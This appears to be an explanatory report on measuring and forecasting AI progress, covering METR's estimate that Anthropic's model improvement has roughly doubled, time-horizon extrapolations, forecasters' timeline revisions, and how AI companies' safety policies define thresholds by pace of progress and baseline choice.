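A real acceleration in maths and coding is more likely than not, because the estimated change in test slopes is too small to explain all of it and the faster pace has continued for two years. It is less certain that the pace doubled, because the slow year after GPT-4 and steeper tests both raise the measured ratio. A ratio between 1.3 and 1.6 would fit the data reasonably well.

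### A second acceleration in 2025 and 2026

In November 2026, METR reported signs of a further speed-up at Anthropic, where its staff had spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

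In the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's variant of the ECI, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations for that lower figure: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

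This comparison uses the faster pace after the 2024 break as its baseline. The recent trend in METR's chart is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. That matches Epoch's figure for the whole frontier after April 2024.

The choice of models matters here as it did in 2024. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the chart with different selections of Anthropic's models and found that a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data well. METR had argued against a jump alone. As with the first reasoning models, an analysis that doesn't allow for a jump will attribute some of it to the slope.

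Public data are mixed. In Epoch's September analysis, no model had set a new ECI record since 9 June. Extending the straight line fitted to the reasoning models gave a predicted record of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the upper edge of that interval. One model at the edge is weak evidence of a new trend, especially because Epoch changed its estimation method in the meantime.

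According to press accounts of METR's November update, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The Bayesian reanalysis had estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months from earlier data (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), so growth may have sped up by about a fifth. The speedup may be smaller for real work, since Naam found that the length of tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

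Outsiders can't repeat the main analysis of Anthropic's models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A change in the index's internal benchmarks could also have affected the trend, and no one outside the company would be able to check.

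## How do these choices affect forecasts and safety thresholds?

A forecast that extends a trend line can go wrong in two ways. An error in level puts the whole line too high or too low, and an error in slope makes it too steep or too flat. For a time horizon that doubles at a constant rate,

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

METR's headline estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and a working month is about 167 hours. The last row of the table starts instead from a 40-hour work week. According to news reports of METR's November 2026 update, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of roughly that length.

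| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Wait if it doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 27 months | 15 months | 14 months |
| 6 hours | 4.8 | 34 months | 19 months | 17 months |
| 40 hours | 2.1 | 14 months | 8 months | 7 months |

Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling to the forecast, however far away the target is. An error in the doubling time affects every doubling, so it matters more for distant targets. Starting from 12 hours, choosing a doubling time of four months instead of seven moves the forecast date for month-long tasks by about a year, and for tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours) by almost two years.

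METR's original 2025 paper extrapolated its trend to month-long tasks and estimated that AI would reach them between late 2028 and early 2031. METR tested this estimate by repeatedly making random changes to its data and recalculating. The analysis didn't cover future changes in the trend or differences between test tasks and real work, which METR considered larger sources of uncertainty. The trend later did change, and a 40-hour time horizon in September 2026 would reach a working month before the end of 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months.

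A more recent forecast also proved too low. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of it being below about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher in case the faster recent trend continued. If the work-week figure is right, the horizon reached about 40 hours months before the end of the year. METR changed its task suite in the meantime, so the comparison is approximate.

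### Extending an index

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their capability scale to October 2028. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on it in August 2025, so at their rate of 0.55 units a year, the frontier would reach about 4.4 by October 2028. The 95% interval for the rate gives a range of 4.1 to 4.8. The same forecast looks much less certain when expressed as a time horizon, because their conversion formula turns that range into roughly 600 to 7,500 hours, or between four months and almost four years of full-time work.

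The interval also assumes a constant rate. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made with their method in September 2024 would have been too low. The ECI can illustrate roughly how large such an error might be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, and the frontier had been rising by 8.3 points a year before the estimated break that spring. At that rate, the record in November 2026 would have been 150, but it was 174. The 24-point gap equals about 20 months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

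### How one group moved away from horizons

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, originally used METR's horizons to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive. It arrives when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for this had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

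Kokotajlo revised the forecast for several reasons, including two changes to its assumptions. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the horizon that an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. If the horizon grows exponentially from about an hour, roughly Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, the faster doubling means it reaches one year 16 months sooner. Lowering the target from three years to one brings the forecast forward by another six months.

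By August the group had found "huge weaknesses" in this approach. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about whether each doubling will be quicker than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, a 12-hour horizon grows to a working month in 13 months, to a working year in 22, and to any finite length within 40. With constant four-month doublings, the working month would take 15 months and the working year 30.

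The group therefore added two other measures, revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simplest uplift model, the gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 when an automated coder arrives. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

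The starting level matters much more for uplift than for horizons. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a range METR found in a study of developers, as something like a lower bound on current uplift. Starting from that level, a gain of 0.04, instead of from a gain of 1 would delay the forecast date by almost two years at the same doubling time. The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging.

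In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) base their November update mainly on METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues derive a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

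The new target is the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. One of their simple methods extends the current rate of progress in AI systems' research judgement, others extend staff reports of uplift or Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated, and another estimates how much uplift each extra ECI point brings. None of these methods extrapolates a time horizon. The forecasters also reran their existing model and kept only the runs that match METR's estimate.

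The forecasters have moved away from horizons but still depend on benchmark trends. The main public measurement behind METR's finding is the slope of Anthropic's variant of the ECI, and including all developers' models lowers the estimated speed-up from 1.9 to 1.4. If AI's share were still 80%, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.3. METR also saw the redacted evidence, so the forecasters have good reason to give METR's overall judgement more weight than the index alone would justify.

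### Policies that refer to the pace of progress

AI companies' safety policies set capability thresholds that call for stronger precautions when reached. Three of these policies define a threshold partly by the speed of AI progress. In the table, Anthropic's wording comes from the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the other two companies' wording comes from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

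| Company | Required pace | Baseline | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the baseline | Both the expected rate and the fastest extended rate without significant AI contributions to research | Two years' progress in one year |
| OpenAI | Five times the baseline | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Not specified |

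Anthropic's threshold also requires that the doubling be plausibly due largely to the automation of research or engineering, and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Alternatively, the threshold is met, regardless of pace, if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. For AI systems past the threshold, Anthropic plans stronger security, comprehensive logs of its own AI development, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

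Doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because their work is only one input to progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would initially have to work four to nine times as fast to double overall progress, and faster still to sustain that rate as easy improvements run out.

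Defining a doubling as two years' progress in one year also avoids part of the problem with units, because a baseline curve reaches a given level on the same date whether that level is expressed in hours or in the logarithm of hours. But the analyst still has to extend the curve into the future, which requires an assumption about its shape.

### Twice as fast as what?

Suppose a developer's models now gain 20 ECI points a year. Whether that is a doubling depends on the baseline.

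| Baseline from Epoch AI's data | Baseline rate | 20 points a year is | Rate needed for a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without extended reasoning | 6 points a year | 3.3 times as fast | 12 |
| Frontier before April 2024 | 8.3 | 2.4 times | 17 |
| Reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | 1.4 times | 28 |
| Frontier after April 2024 | 15.5 | 1.3 times | 31 |

OpenAI's baseline year, 2024, contains the estimated break, so five times the baseline rate is 42 points a year using the rate before the break or 78 using the rate after it.

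Anthropic has changed its baseline more than once. According to Anterola and colleagues, the baseline was the period from 2018 to 2024 up to version 3.0 of its policy (February 2026). Version 3.2 used the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI. By version 3.4, in July, progress also had to be twice as fast as the fastest rate over at least three model generations without such contributions.

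The last change prevents false alarms from comparing new models with an unusually slow period, such as the year after GPT-4. It also lets Anthropic reach a faster pace before its threshold applies. Someone still has to decide when AI's contributions became significant, because progress after that date can't count towards the baseline. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, including that year would make the baseline too high.

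Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all three companies, under which a model crosses the threshold if it causes progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. They chose these numbers because the extra progress matches Anthropic's doubling. Three months at five times the trend rate produces 15 months' worth of progress, which is 12 months more than usual, the same gain as from a year at twice the trend rate.

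To measure the pace, an auditor takes the difference in score between a company's newest record-setting model and its most recent record-setter from at least three months earlier, divides it by the time between them, and compares the result with a fixed baseline. Anterola and colleagues applied this rule to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. The card uses Anthropic's variant of the ECI, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the public index.

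Mythos Preview scored 161 about four and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Anterola and colleagues used the rise from Claude 3 Opus (122) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138) as the baseline, which gives 16.4 points a year. The recent rate was therefore 2.7 times the baseline, well short of five times. Other baseline periods give very different ratios with the same scores.

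| Baseline period | Points a year | Pace of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.4 | 2.7 times the baseline |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3 | 3.3 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 times |

Anterola and colleagues read the scores from a chart, so small errors are likely. If Opus 4.5's true score were 144 instead of 145, the last ratio would be 5.8 and Mythos Preview would cross the threshold. The baseline covers only nine months, which is too short to be reliable, and it ends at the same model where the recent period starts. An error that lowers that model's score therefore makes the baseline rate slower and the recent rate faster.

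The two rules also aren't fully interchangeable. A company that progressed at 2.7 times the baseline rate for a little over seven months would gain the same extra year of progress without ever reaching five times the baseline. It could even continue at four times the baseline indefinitely without crossing the proposed threshold. This gap may be acceptable in a minimum that every company has in effect already agreed to, but it would make the threshold a poor substitute for Anthropic's own rule.

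### Just below two

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how much can depend on a small difference near the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up research substantially but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of 2 and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

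METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, concludes from the public evidence that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

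The public measurements are too imprecise to show whether Anthropic's ratio exceeds the threshold of 2. METR estimates a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If errors in the logarithm of the ratio are normally distributed, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%. Some other reasonable choices in METR's analysis would put Anthropic clearly below the threshold, and others would put it clearly above.

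METR's baseline falls mostly after the 2024 break, so the slow year after GPT-4 doesn't explain the result. The cause is harder to establish. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the initial acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic's policy requires only that automation is plausibly responsible for much of the doubling, so METR's guess of 80% would meet that condition even if it were much too high. So whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends mostly on the ratio of two slopes.

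### Why use an index at all?

An index at least applies the same formula to every model, and the alternatives have serious problems too. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions unreliably. Staff estimates of uplift have since risen to about 12 times, according to Cotra, while METR's earlier study of developers found 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low.

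Anterola and colleagues argue that benchmarks are currently the only practical way to measure the speed of progress objectively. An index can support a threshold based on pace without capturing everything a model can do, as long as it captures how quickly models' abilities change. Faster progress gives people less time to prepare for cyberattacks or biological misuse, so it may justify extra precautions even if nobody can show that AI caused the speedup.

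Anterola and colleagues cite a test in which Ho and colleagues removed benchmarks at random. That test can't detect a bias shared by most benchmarks, but Anterola and colleagues also recommend checking how each newly added benchmark affects the result.

The most useful safeguard is a fixed baseline period. Suppose progress speeds up by 40% every year and a company always compares each year's rate of progress with the previous year's. The ratio would stay at 1.4, even though after three years progress would be about 2.7 times as fast as at the start. Companies and auditors could agree on the baseline period and the list of models in advance, so that no one could choose a baseline after seeing the new scores.

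Relying on release dates is another weakness, because a company could delay a launch to make its progress look slower. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, and suggest that external auditors may have to check it. To find out whether AI is causing an acceleration, they suggest looking at benchmarks of AI research skills and at growth in computing power. A jump in computing power at the same time as the break would point to another cause. Even a perfect measurement would come late, because a model's effect on research only shows up in the scores of later models.

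RAND, a US policy research organisation, recommends that governments combine several imperfect signals and decide in advance which events will make them reconsider their plans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests two such triggers: AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. The first trigger is a level of capability rather than a ratio of growth rates, so it needs no baseline period. If the latest time horizons are about 40 hours, a two-week project (80 working hours) is only one doubling away.
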